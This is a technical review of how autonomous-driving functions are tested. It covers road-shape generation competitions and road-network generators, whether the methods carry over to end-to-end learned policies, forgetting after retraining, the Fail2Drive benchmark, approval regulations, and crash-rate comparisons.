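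The lower speed makes DAVE-2's failures easier to interpret. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the tightest that Blattner and colleagues allow, a car at 25 km/h has a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², which ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. If the competition's limit on sharp turns was similar, the 2024 failures came from poor steering, not from roads that were physically impossible at that speed. At 35 km/h the same curve would require 9.5 m/s², which is at or beyond the limit of ordinary tyres, so the cause of the 2022 failures is less clear.

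It is unknown whether both driving functions failed on the same roads. Each tool ran a separate search for each function, and neither report describes testing DAVE-2 on the roads where BeamNG.AI failed, or the reverse. That test would have required few resources and been very informative.

The tools ranked differently on the two drivers, which suggests that BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2 failed on different roads. In 2022 WOGAN found by far the most failures of BeamNG.AI, which failed on about 29% of the valid roads WOGAN generated, but DAVE-2 failed on only 0.4% of WOGAN's roads. AmbieGen's rates were 18% for BeamNG.AI and 4% for DAVE-2. In 2024 OptAngle led on BeamNG.AI and CRAG led on DAVE-2.

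However, WOGAN's result has another explanation. Its score was the largest share of the car's body outside the lane. Peltomäki and colleagues observed that DAVE-2 often scored close to zero on random roads, which left WOGAN's networks with little to learn from. They believe they should have measured the car's distance from the lane edges, which varies even when the car stays inside the lane. They had also developed WOGAN mainly on BeamNG.AI. So the score that guides a search may need adjusting for each driving function, even though the test itself does not.

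Khatiri and colleagues provide more direct evidence that different driving functions fail on different roads. They trained models to predict from a road's shape whether a car would leave its lane. The models predicted well for the driving function that supplied their training data and worse for another. Both driving functions had perfect knowledge of the road, so the difference did not come from cameras or learning. A learned policy that sees only what is in front of it might well differ even more. So the search carries over to a new driving function, but the bad roads it finds may not, and testers would then have to search again for each policy.

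### Learning from roads already driven

Simulation is slow, so researchers have tried to reuse old results. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 32,580 simulated drives on roads generated by Frenetic, its successor FreneticV, and AmbieGen. A drive failed if more than half of the car left its lane, which happened in 12,654 cases. Each record contains the car's path and simulated sensor readings, so researchers can study failures without running a simulator.

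The competitions have moved in the same direction. In 2025 the tools had to pick the SensoDat roads on which the car would fail, rather than generate roads as before. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) report in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* that the car failed on 80% of the roads chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, compared with 38% of roads chosen at random.

For *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025), ITS4SDC's developers ran BeamNG.AI on 10,000 Frenetic roads, and it failed on 3,853. Neither the number of turns nor their average angle or radius separated failures from successes, although the developers had expected the failing roads to have more turns or tighter ones. A sharp curve near the start was often harmless because the car was still slow, while a gentle curve after a long straight could send the car off the road. The developers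 therefore used a network that takes the road as a sequence of angles and lengths.

This agrees with the Aachen result that a road combining a curve and a junction was harder than either alone. It also counts against testing one curve at a time, because a tester who varies only the radius of a single bend with a fixed approach will miss failures that depend on what came before the bend. The simulator's driving function also has a setting for how much risk it takes in bends, and changing this setting can make it fail on a road it could otherwise handle.

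In 2026 the task was to put tests in order so that failures come early. The ICST edition, which Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026) report in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, scored each ordering with a standard measure called APFD. For n tests of which m fail, with the i-th failing test at position TFᵢ,

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TFₘ)/(n·m) + 1/(2n).

A random order scores about 0.5. The best tool, RoadFury, averaged 0.80 and reached the first failure after 52 seconds of simulated driving, versus 146 seconds for a random order. When m of n tests fail, a perfect order scores 1 − m/(2n), which is about 0.81 if 39% of the tests fail, as in SensoDat as a whole, so RoadFury is close to the maximum.

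That is a little suspicious, because SensoDat is public and some of the tools came with models their developers had already trained. Those models may have been trained on the same roads the organisers used to test them. Reliability was also uneven. The entry EagleSemble returned a valid order in only 14.5% of cases. The tool from a parallel event, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), had reached 14.3% there.

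The 2025 and 2026 editions show that a network can learn which roads are hard for a given driving function. They provide little evidence about learned driving policies, because the learned part is the tool that chooses the tests. The drives appear to come from BeamNG.AI, which Güllü and colleagues ran when they followed the 2025 competition's settings. If failure predictors transfer poorly between driving functions, retraining a policy may also make old results less useful. A SANER 2026 conference paper goes somewhat further: it ranks roads by shape, difficulty and past failures, and tries the ranking on several driving systems from the research literature.

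### From a single road to a network

All the generation competitions used the same plain setting, a flat road across a field of grass on a sunny day. The road had two lanes of fixed width, with no junctions and no other traffic. The tools could vary only one of the four properties that the Aachen group varied in 2023, the sharpness of bends, although they could combine many bends in one road. The 2025 organisers hoped to add obstacles and weather, and the organisers of the 2026 ICST edition still list them as plans. DAVE-2 is a camera-to-steering network, which makes it a poor stand-in for current designs. Its training data excluded any drive in which the car left its lane, so the network had no examples of how to get back.

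To test whether a policy picks the right exit from a roundabout, a generator has to vary the road network's topology, not only its bends. *ROADGEN* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assembles road networks from eight kinds of component: straights, curves, changes in the number of lanes, forks, T-junctions, crossings, U-shaped bends and roundabouts. With up to six lanes and seven kinds of lane marking, this gives 242 templates.

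The program places one piece and lists its open ends. At an open end, it finds templates with matching lanes and markings, picks the one it has used least, and checks that the new piece does not overlap the rest of the network. It stops when the network has the required number of pieces, between four and eight in the experiments. By choosing the least-used template, the program used all 242 templates within 1.24 hours on average, compared with 7.75 hours when it chose at random.

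RoadGen then removes networks with the same topology. It treats each network as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and compares which kinds of component are joined to which. This comparison is coarse enough that a roundabout with three straight roads attached counts as a duplicate of a chain in which two roundabouts alternate with two straight roads, because every connection in both joins a roundabout to a straight road. A driver would find the two quite different, so RoadGen may discard some of the variety it was built to produce. After this step, 24 hours of generation left between 400 and 580 networks for each size, on average only 3.9% more than random assembly.

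Yang and colleagues converted a sample of the networks into maps and 3D scenes. This worked for 92% to 96% of them, and the rest failed because their U-shaped bends were too tight. Every converted network ran in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, so the roads are usable. Yang and colleagues did not report how well Apollo drove on them. RoadGen's T-junctions all meet at right angles, so it does not cover the range of junction angles that the Aachen group tested.

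Newer generators learn from real maps instead of following assembly rules. HDMapGen (2021) was an early example for small areas. ControlMap (Farag, Wäldele and Yao, 2026) lets the tester choose the layout. It takes an ordinary street map and fills in the lanes with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Farag and colleagues trained it on Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore and tested it on Boston, where it followed the given street layout but left out some small connecting lanes that the street map did not show. This matters for testing because a slip road or an odd connector may be what confuses a policy.

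*RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) generates whole road networks without a starting map. Li and colleagues trained it on about 58,000 pieces of OpenStreetMap data, each covering roughly 2 by 2 kilometres, from 144 cities. A neural network first produces a skeleton of main roads in a chosen style and density. A rule-based procedure then grows side streets from the skeleton, roughly following its direction, and connects loose road ends. Finally, the program assigns lanes to each road, connects them at junctions and exports the result in OpenDRIVE or OpenStreetMap format.

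RoadWeaver's maps look more like a city than RoadGen's do. Loops connect 85% of their junctions and other nodes, so a car can usually reach a place by more than one route. RoadGen's maps have no loops, because RoadGen only adds pieces at open ends. RoadWeaver also generates a map in less than four seconds, whereas RoadGen takes from about 50 seconds to several minutes. Lane ends that should meet are 0.24 metres apart on average in RoadWeaver's maps, compared with 4.80 metres in RoadGen's. Even 0.24 metres may matter in a driving test. A car 1.8 metres wide has about 0.7 metres to spare on each side of a 3.25-metre lane, and a policy that follows the map closely would have to move sideways suddenly by a third of that margin.

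Li and colleagues imported 100 RoadWeaver maps into a simulator and had the simulator's route planner attempt 1,000 routes, 98.7% of which it found. They did not run a learned driving policy on the maps. Some other experiments have run learned policies on generated road networks, notably those using the older generator PGDrive, but tools that search for failures have so far worked mostly on single roads.

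## The case that the method does not carry over

The road searches treated the driving function as a closed box and found roads that DAVE-2 could not drive. But automotive engineers also want to know which part of the system caused a bad score, and they count on the other parts staying the same while they repair it. A learned policy may not have separate parts that can be diagnosed and repaired in this way.

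Nobody appears to have published this objection to road variation specifically. The steps of the argument come from separate work on test methods, system design and retraining. The closest thing to an open disagreement is about tests that vary other vehicles. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) limit their method to systems made of several modules, because they consider these easier to interpret and more common in industry. The second reason is weaker now that Waymo and Tesla train their commercial systems end to end. The method uses only the recorded movements of the vehicles, so it seems compatible with a learned policy.

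In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four end-to-end systems in the same way they had already tested four modular ones. In one test, the car has to join or cross a priority road while one vehicle approaches at the speed limit and another stands still beyond the junction. The researchers measure from outside how fast the car can brake and accelerate, then choose the distances so that a safe manoeuvre is only just possible. All four end-to-end systems had safety problems, including accidents and departures from the road. This is good evidence that a test can work on both designs without access to their internals, though it varied positions and speeds, not the shape of the road. A companion paper, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), cautions that the validity of a test still depends on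 how the tested system chooses its manoeuvres.

### Perfect sensors and a perfect map

Becker and colleagues replaced their prototype's perception with an ideal sensor model to keep the set-up simple, and gave the planner an exact lane map. The scores therefore measure planning and control assuming error-free perception. The prototype could still pass on a bend where a real camera would lose sight of the lane line.

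This division of labour makes sense for a modular driving function, because another team can test perception separately. A camera-to-steering network has no input for a lane map, and an engineer could not insert one partway through the network. The tester therefore has to render the road, including its surface, markings and lighting, and the score then measures perception as well as steering.

Networks like UniAD are an intermediate case, because an engineer can read a lane map from them but would find it harder to write one in. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, describe the connections between the parts of such networks as learned interfaces. The parts exchange numbers whose meaning emerged in training, and none of these numbers is a curve radius that an engineer could change.

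However, many learned planners don't take camera images as input. Examples are PlanT, ChauffeurNet, and the two planners that *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Guan and colleagues also list HD maps as a possible input to end-to-end systems. To test a planner that doesn't use camera images, engineers can keep the Aachen set-up and only have to convert each generated road into a different format.

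There is also evidence that perfect input can expose faults in a learned planner. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven learned models in CARLA on pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic, but one has a single deliberate change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions from the simulator, had the best combined score of the seven on the familiar routes, 86.4 out of 100. On the changed routes it fell to 64.8, below a model that relied on its own sensors. At one kind of roadworks, removing the traffic cones but leaving the large warning sign cut its score from 100 to 0. Poor perception cannot explain this, so the fault must lie in what the planner learned. An ideal sensor model is useful for finding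 such faults, although this test changed the roadworks and not the road's permanent shape.

### Testing the parts separately

Testing the parts separately also reduces the number of tests. *Functional Decomposition Approach*, a 2020 dissertation by Amersbach at the Technical University of Darmstadt, develops a method in which engineers test each part only with the parameters that affect it. Suppose a tester wants to try five values of each of six parameters, and the parameters affect the parts of a modular system as follows.

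| Parameter (five values each) | Perception | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve radius | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lane width | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Height of the sun | Yes | No | No |
| Wear of the lane markings | Yes | No | No |
| Wear of the tyres | No | No | Yes |
| Combinations to test | 5⁴ = 625 | 5³ = 125 | 5³ = 125 |

Testing every combination on the whole system takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. Testing the parts separately takes 625 + 125 + 125 = 875, about 18 times fewer. The difference grows with every parameter that affects only one part. If the tester adds five levels of dirt on the camera, testing the whole system takes 78,125 runs, compared with 3,375 for the separate parts. Amersbach estimates that the method can reduce the number of test cases by up to two orders of magnitude, depending on how finely the tester divides each range and how many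 combinations the tests have to cover.

The Aachen experiments use the same simplification. Becker and colleagues could leave out the sun and the paint on the road because neither can change the result when the sensor model is ideal.

The method divides the driving function into independent layers, defines the interfaces between them, and sets a criterion for each layer. Perception might pass if it locates the edges of the lane to within 10 centimetres. The planner then has to cope with lane edges that are wrong by up to 10 centimetres, because otherwise the separate results cannot be combined into a result for the car. A camera-to-steering network has no interface at which to state such a tolerance. A low sun might change how the network steers in a narrow lane but not in a wide one, and because nobody can rule this out in advance, the number of combinations to test goes back to 15,625.

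Real modular systems meet the condition only approximately, though. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, point out that later functions can correct earlier mistakes. If glare hides the car in front for one camera frame, object tracking will probably fill the gap, so perception can fail its own test without putting anyone in danger. Feedback between the parts is a bigger problem. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, expect separate safety checks to reach their limits as perception, prediction and planning come to influence one another. Every value passed between the parts may be permissible while the loop still produces bad behaviour. A modular system with strong feedback would therefore lose some of the saving too.

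Testing takes more work without the saving, but each result is still as valid as before. A search for roads that cause failures doesn't try every combination anyway, and it can still find them, as it did with DAVE-2. The number of combinations matters when a developer wants to claim that the tests cover a whole range of conditions. The planning column of the table still applies to a learned planner that reads a map, provided that separate tests cover whatever supplies the map.

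Mathematical proof may eventually replace some of the counting for camera networks. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies formal verification, which proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs, to a network that steers in poor visibility. All the evidence comes from two simulated roads, so the method has so far covered the visibility parameters but not the shape of the road.

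### Finding the faulty part

Engineers can trace an error in a modular system to a particular module, but Kapse finds that errors in end-to-end systems are hard to trace. IPG Automotive, which sells the CarMaker simulator used in Aachen, says that when any complete system is tested at once, an error could come from anywhere between the sensor input and the steering output, so the test does little to locate it. Safety standards are also written for systems with separate parts. According to *Testing Between the Test Cases*, ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list, and it needs adapting before it can accommodate machine learning.

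The Aachen studies do little to demonstrate this advantage. The prototype's architecture allows engineers to trace a fault by testing its parts one at a time, but Becker and colleagues report no such tests. Except for the errors in stopping position, their explanations are conjectures, introduced with phrases like "may be explained by".

Some learned policies also allow part of this work. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the perception outputs from crashes of TransFuser++, a network that uses a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. In one crash on a blocked road, the network correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed. In another, the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the network's output showed no object there. An engineer would reasonably look for the first fault in planning and the second in perception.

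The same experiments show why such outputs can mislead. When a parked car stood at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ and another network, HiP-AD, often predicted the angle most common in their training data. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the car anyway, so a wrong intermediate output does not prove that the plan will be wrong. With a camera-to-steering network, an engineer does not have even these intermediate outputs to examine.

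Engineers can also look for the cause in the development process instead of the software. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies hazard analysis to the training, validation and operation of an end-to-end motorway driving system. It lists failure to account for regional differences in slip road design as one cause of unsafe behaviour. Varying the road could expose this fault, and the remedy would be more varied training data. The analysis identifies possible failures but does not measure how often they occur.

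The cause of a failure matters less when deciding whether to release a vehicle than when fixing its policy. If a car leaves its lane on a 30-metre bend that it should be able to drive, it has failed, and the developer has to fix the problem or keep the car off such bends, whatever the cause.

### Repair by retraining

Ullrich and colleagues describe a benefit of the modular designs now in use. If the interfaces between modules are fixed, engineers can update one module without rechecking the entire system, as long as the new version meets its specification. A developer who improves the lane detector can test the detector and keep the planner's old results. A single network has no such boundary, because the same learned weights steer the car on every road. If it fails on tight left-hand bends and the developer retrains it with more of them, its behaviour on gentle right-hand bends may change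 too, so the tests it passed there don't show that the new version would pass them. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through further training catastrophic forgetting.

The most detailed figures come from *ContinualDrive*. Li, Mao and colleagues further trained two learned planners on seven groups of recorded driving, one after another, and compared the results with the original versions on the same 56 simulated scenarios. The original version of PlanTF, one of the two planners, passed 32 of these. Over 12 retraining runs, 146 passes turned into failures (about 38% of the earlier passes) and 56 failures turned into passes (about 19% of the earlier failures).

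Chance can also change which tests a planner passes, even when the developer changes nothing deliberately. When the researchers repeated a run with the same data and method but a different random seed, the two planners disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the new training data, reduces the damage. In the main run, Diffusion Planner lost 28 of its 48 passes when the researchers trained only small added layers, but only one when they also used replay. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, the version with replay still scored 0.820, slightly below the original's 0.851.

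These experiments do not directly test repairing a policy after it fails on certain roads. The groups are named for situations such as following another car or waiting for pedestrians, but in five of them fewer than 5% of the training samples are of the named type. The new data was ordinary driving rather than a correction for particular failures. Both planners also receive a description of the scene instead of images.

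Results for policies that start from sensor data are less detailed but point the same way. The experiment closest to a repair is in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), where retraining a whole end-to-end model on hard cases caused severe forgetting. Adding small adapter modules instead led to 41% fewer forgotten cases. In *MindDrive* (2025), too many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) lowered a policy's success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes this to forgetting, although the drop alone does not rule out other effects of overtraining. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a driving model that overlooks rocks and kerbs that its base model recognised before training on driving data. The kerbs are especially relevant because they mark the edge of the road.

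The risk of forgetting is a reason to vary the road more often, by running every road again after each update. Generated roads suit this well because a computer can create and score them without new recordings or human labels. The 1,460 roads in the later Aachen study, for example, could become a standard check for each new version of a policy.

The tester would have to change the check, though. Once developers have trained on the failed roads, success on those roads may reflect memorisation, so each round should include new roads from the same templates. The tester should also retrain with several random seeds, to avoid mistaking a chance difference for an improvement. Even with both precautions, the tester can't keep old results as they could with a modular system, so every version of the policy needs its own complete set. This difference between the systems is smaller if the modules are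 learned, because retraining a learned planner can change how it drives on any road even when perception stays the same.

### The road and its appearance

Tightening a bend changes only the coordinates that a map-reading planner receives, but it changes much of the image that a camera-based policy receives. The far end of the road disappears from view sooner, trees or guardrails fill more of the picture, and the sun moves across it faster as the car turns. If the policy leaves its lane, the cause may be the tighter radius or the low sun that the car faces halfway round the bend.

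Camera input complicates the comparison between left-hand and right-hand bends that exposed a fault in the Aachen prototype. Mirroring the road is enough when the input is a map. But a camera also records the light and the background, which differ because the car leaves the two bends facing in different directions. A fair comparison would therefore have to mirror the sun, the shadows and everything beside the road as well.

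A change in appearance can affect a driving model greatly or not at all, so a tester cannot assume either result. In one set of *Fail2Drive* scenarios, a wall blocks the road, and four of the five walls carry a full-size photograph of a road. The four strongest learned models fell from scores of around 100 to 0. Several of them treated the printed road as a continuation of the real one, and SimLingo adjusted its planned path to follow it. The photographs don't fully explain the scores, since a model must also have failed at the plain brick wall to score 0. When Gerstenecker and colleagues put snow, stickers and other textures on stop signs, three of the four models were unaffected.

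A tester can adapt the paired design of *Fail2Drive* to separate the two influences. Gerstenecker and colleagues keep the road fixed and change an object or its appearance. The tester would instead keep the light, road surface and surroundings fixed and change the radius of the bend, then repeat the test in different light to see whether radius and light interact. Suppose a policy leaves its lane at noon on 2 of 100 gentle bends and 10 of 100 tight ones. When the sun is low, it leaves its lane on 4 of the same gentle bends and 40 of the tight ones. Tight bends are harder for this policy in any light, but most of the additional failures occur only on tight bends in low sun, so a test at noon would miss them.

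The road-generation competitions already kept most of the scene's appearance fixed, so it is more likely that the shape of the road caused DAVE-2's failures. It also means those results cover only one kind of surroundings and weather.

Some mixing of the road's shape with its appearance is unavoidable, and it need not count against the test. A camera policy can only tell from the image that a bend is tight. If it misjudges the bend because tight bends look unfamiliar, it has still failed to handle a tight bend. The tester needs to separate the road's shape from everything that could have been different on the same road, such as the weather or the trees.

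A second driver on the same road can help show whether the road or the policy is at fault. Gerstenecker and colleagues check that their scenarios are solvable with a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's own data, and it scored 94.6 on the changed routes. On generated roads, such a driver could use the exact lane map while the learned policy used the camera. If the rule-based driver stayed in its lane and the learned policy did not, the road was drivable in that car, and the fault would lie in the policy's perception or in how it acted on the image.

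All these comparisons require the tester to know the exact shape of the road in the image. Conventional computer graphics guarantee this because the program draws the image from the road file. Neural rendering simulators learn to reproduce real scenes from recordings, and their images are more realistic. But *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes certifying their geometry as an open problem and says they currently require too much computation for its own tests, which need many repeated runs. For now, a tester who wants to know whether a policy fails at a lane width of 3.0 metres but not at 3.25 therefore has to accept less realistic images.

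## The case for testing against traffic and obstacles first

Generating roads and simulating drives on them takes time that a developer could spend on other tests. A tight bend may make a driving function fail, but an engineer can still expect more harm from cars that cut in, pedestrians who step out and objects that block the lane. On this view, a tester with a limited budget should vary those first. Regulators and researchers express this view mainly through the scenarios they choose.

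### Why rare encounters come first

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce the test driving that a safety argument needs. Every method had gaps, and none could replace test driving entirely. The paper distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal crashes. The average risk per kilometre is roughly the sum of f·p·h over all types of scenario, where f is how often a car meets the scenario per kilometre, p is the chance that it fails there, and h is the harm from a failure. Testing is most useful where this product may be large and the tester does not yet know p.

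At city speeds, the harm h is a reason to test against traffic first. A car moving at 25 km/h can seriously injure a pedestrian, but if it drifts out of its lane on an empty street, it may hit a kerb. On a rural road the difference largely disappears, because a car that runs wide in a bend at 90 km/h can hit a tree or an oncoming lorry.

Frequency is another, less obvious reason to test against traffic and obstacles first. A car meets bends and junctions on every trip, so ordinary test driving soon shows whether a policy can handle the common ones. A child running out from behind a parked van might not appear in thousands of hours of driving, so testers have to stage the event. This reasoning is weaker for unusual roads, because a junction at 35 degrees may be just as rare on a test fleet's routes.

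### Scenarios built around other vehicles

PEGASUS, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used an automated motorway system as its example. These priorities make sense on a motorway, because most sudden dangers there involve another vehicle. The project's basic scenarios therefore describe how a neighbouring vehicle gets in the car's way, for example by braking ahead of it or moving into its lane.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving for part of a trip. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation uses a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" in three scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead cuts out and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

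De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) summarise one of the driver models in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. The driver starts braking 0.6 seconds after the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, and the deceleration then builds up at 12.65 m/s³ to a maximum of 7.59 m/s². If the driver is travelling at 100 km/h and another car cuts in at a steady 60 km/h, the gap initially closes at 11.1 m/s. It shrinks by 6.7 metres before the driver brakes, by 6.2 metres while the deceleration builds up and by 5.1 metres under full braking, or 18 metres in total. A collision therefore counts as preventable if the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 15 metres ahead.

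Every quantity in this calculation describes a vehicle or a driver. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's version of the cut-in, the only measurement of the road is the distance the other car moves sideways, which is fixed at 3.5 metres. The regulation does include a separate test of lane keeping on roads of different curvature.

Even the traffic scenarios depend on choices that nobody has fully justified. De Gelder and Op den Camp replayed real manoeuvres from German motorways and compared them with simplified versions like those in the regulation, where a car that cuts in keeps a constant speed. The simplification significantly changed which simulated drives failed, and other sets of parameters came closer to the real manoeuvres. A supporter of testing traffic first could reasonably want to solve this problem before varying the road as well.

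ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, divides hazards into those that affect perception, those that come from traffic and those that affect vehicle control. Its traffic scenarios combine a type of road section, such as a main carriageway or a merge, with a manoeuvre by the car under test and one by a neighbouring vehicle. The road's shape matters mainly because it can hide something from the sensors or make the car harder to control.

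Researchers have followed the regulators. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiles 70 test items from ISO 34504 and from consumer safety programmes in China and Europe. Its illustrated examples are a cut-in, a cut-out, a braking vehicle and a pedestrian crossing. It also tests with degraded sensor data. In simulated snow, a camera-based object detector's score in the pedestrian scenario fell from 0.883 to 0.072, while a lidar-based detector stayed at 0.621. A developer who finds a weakness this large has good reason to put off tests that vary the shape of the road.

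Traffic tests also have gaps. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that most tests use one automated car among scripted vehicles. In their example, the automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but when both cars are automated, with the same starting points and destinations as before, they collide because each reacts to the other. Their search keeps the map fixed and varies the cars and the traffic-light timing.

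### What the approval rules ask about the road

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has more specific road requirements. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. The vehicle must keep its lane on "different curvatures", and authorities test it on real roads at any T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts that its operational design domain includes. The junction tests must include drives with no vehicle ahead.

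The regulation is precise about traffic but gives no curve radii or junction angles. For example, at a closing speed of 30 km/h, a vehicle with belted passengers must avoid a car that cuts in with more than 0.94 seconds to collision, if that car was visible beforehand. Even the lane-keeping test must include a vehicle that swerves ahead and another that drives close alongside. The guidance on analysing the operational design domain mentions physical infrastructure, but its worked example lists vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and signals.

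Two other provisions leave room for varying the road. Vehicles with standing passengers must normally stay within a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s², which limits them to about 25 km/h on a bend with a 20-metre radius. A tester can check this on an empty road. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions that may occur where it operates. Generated roads could supply part of that evidence, although simulation alone is not enough for approval.

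In March 2026 the Commission added rules for automated parking in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The rules test obstacles and road shape together. A tester places the smallest road user that the system can detect at eight kinds of location, six of which involve a curve or a ramp. This compromise is sensible for a car park, where a bend is dangerous mostly because it may hide an obstacle.

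The newest rules are global, and a UN agency announced their adoption on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two texts because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of the 1998 agreement, including the United States.

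| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks about the road |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Lane keeping on different curvatures |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, amended in 2026 | In force | Curves, T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts, without set values |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Evidence of safety across the vehicle's operating conditions |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but each country decides how to use it | The same general approach |
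| ISO 34503 | Published in 2023 | A common way to describe roads, with no required tests |

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The global technical regulation requires a safety case and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulators are still writing the guidance on how much testing is enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to judge coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together. According to a footnote, none of these can robustly document coverage alone. Under this proposal, a manufacturer could not rely on a long list of cut-ins from one kind of road.

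ISO 34503 provides terms for curves, slopes, lanes and junctions, which a manufacturer could use to describe the operating environment a vehicle is meant to handle. The standard does not specify how many of these features to test.

None of these rules appears to set separate driving tests for learned systems. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the global approach technology neutral. The drafting papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) include a clarification of a statement on artificial intelligence, so the subject came up. But *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, contains an outline with no separate part for learned systems.

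The EU regulation mentions learning only where it requires manufacturers to document how "continuous learning algorithms" process data. This requirement seems aimed at systems that keep learning in use, which would exclude a policy that developers train and then freeze. Other parts of the regulation are easier to apply to a modular system than to a camera-to-steering network, where most of the inputs are pixels and most of the driving happens inside one unit. The manufacturer must list every input and explain how it affects the vehicle's behaviour, and describe the function of each unit and the signals between units. The authority also checks how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any single unit.

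### What crash records can settle

Waymo's record shows that the differences between types of conflict can be large. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles of driving and compares the fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark |
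|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 96% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| With a cyclist | 82% lower |
| With a motorcyclist | 82% lower |

Single-vehicle crashes, the type most likely to reflect trouble with the road itself, were also significantly rarer than among human drivers, and no type of crash was significantly more common. Crashes between vehicles at junctions accounted for the largest reduction, which supports the claim that handling other road users well prevents many injuries. The results are less useful for planning the next test, because the 96% reduction measures how much better the fleet is than people at junctions, while the tester needs to know which crashes remain and why.

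In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most situations. But their odds were 1.98 times as high while turning and 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk. These are odds from accident records, not rates per mile or per turn. A test fleet that drives mostly on city streets makes more turns than an average car, which could explain part of the difference.

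The result for turns does not clearly favour testing either traffic or roads first. A car turning left across traffic has to follow a tight curve while judging a gap between oncoming cars. If it hits one, the crash report will probably record the turn and the other vehicle, but not the radius of the curve or the angle of the junction. The shape of the road may therefore have caused a crash that looks like a traffic problem.

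### A hundred pairs of routes

Experiments with learned models support the traffic-first view more directly. For the Fail2Drive benchmark, released in April 2026, Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes on Town 13, a CARLA map of 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. The two routes in each pair differ by one change, either to an object or to the behaviour it requires, and each change belongs to one of 17 new classes of scenario. The routes are short, averaging 219 metres, so each failure has one likely cause. Every model drove all the routes with three random seeds.

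| Driver | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' average loss of 22.8% is relative. In absolute terms, their mean success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo did best on familiar routes but lost the largest shares of their success rates.

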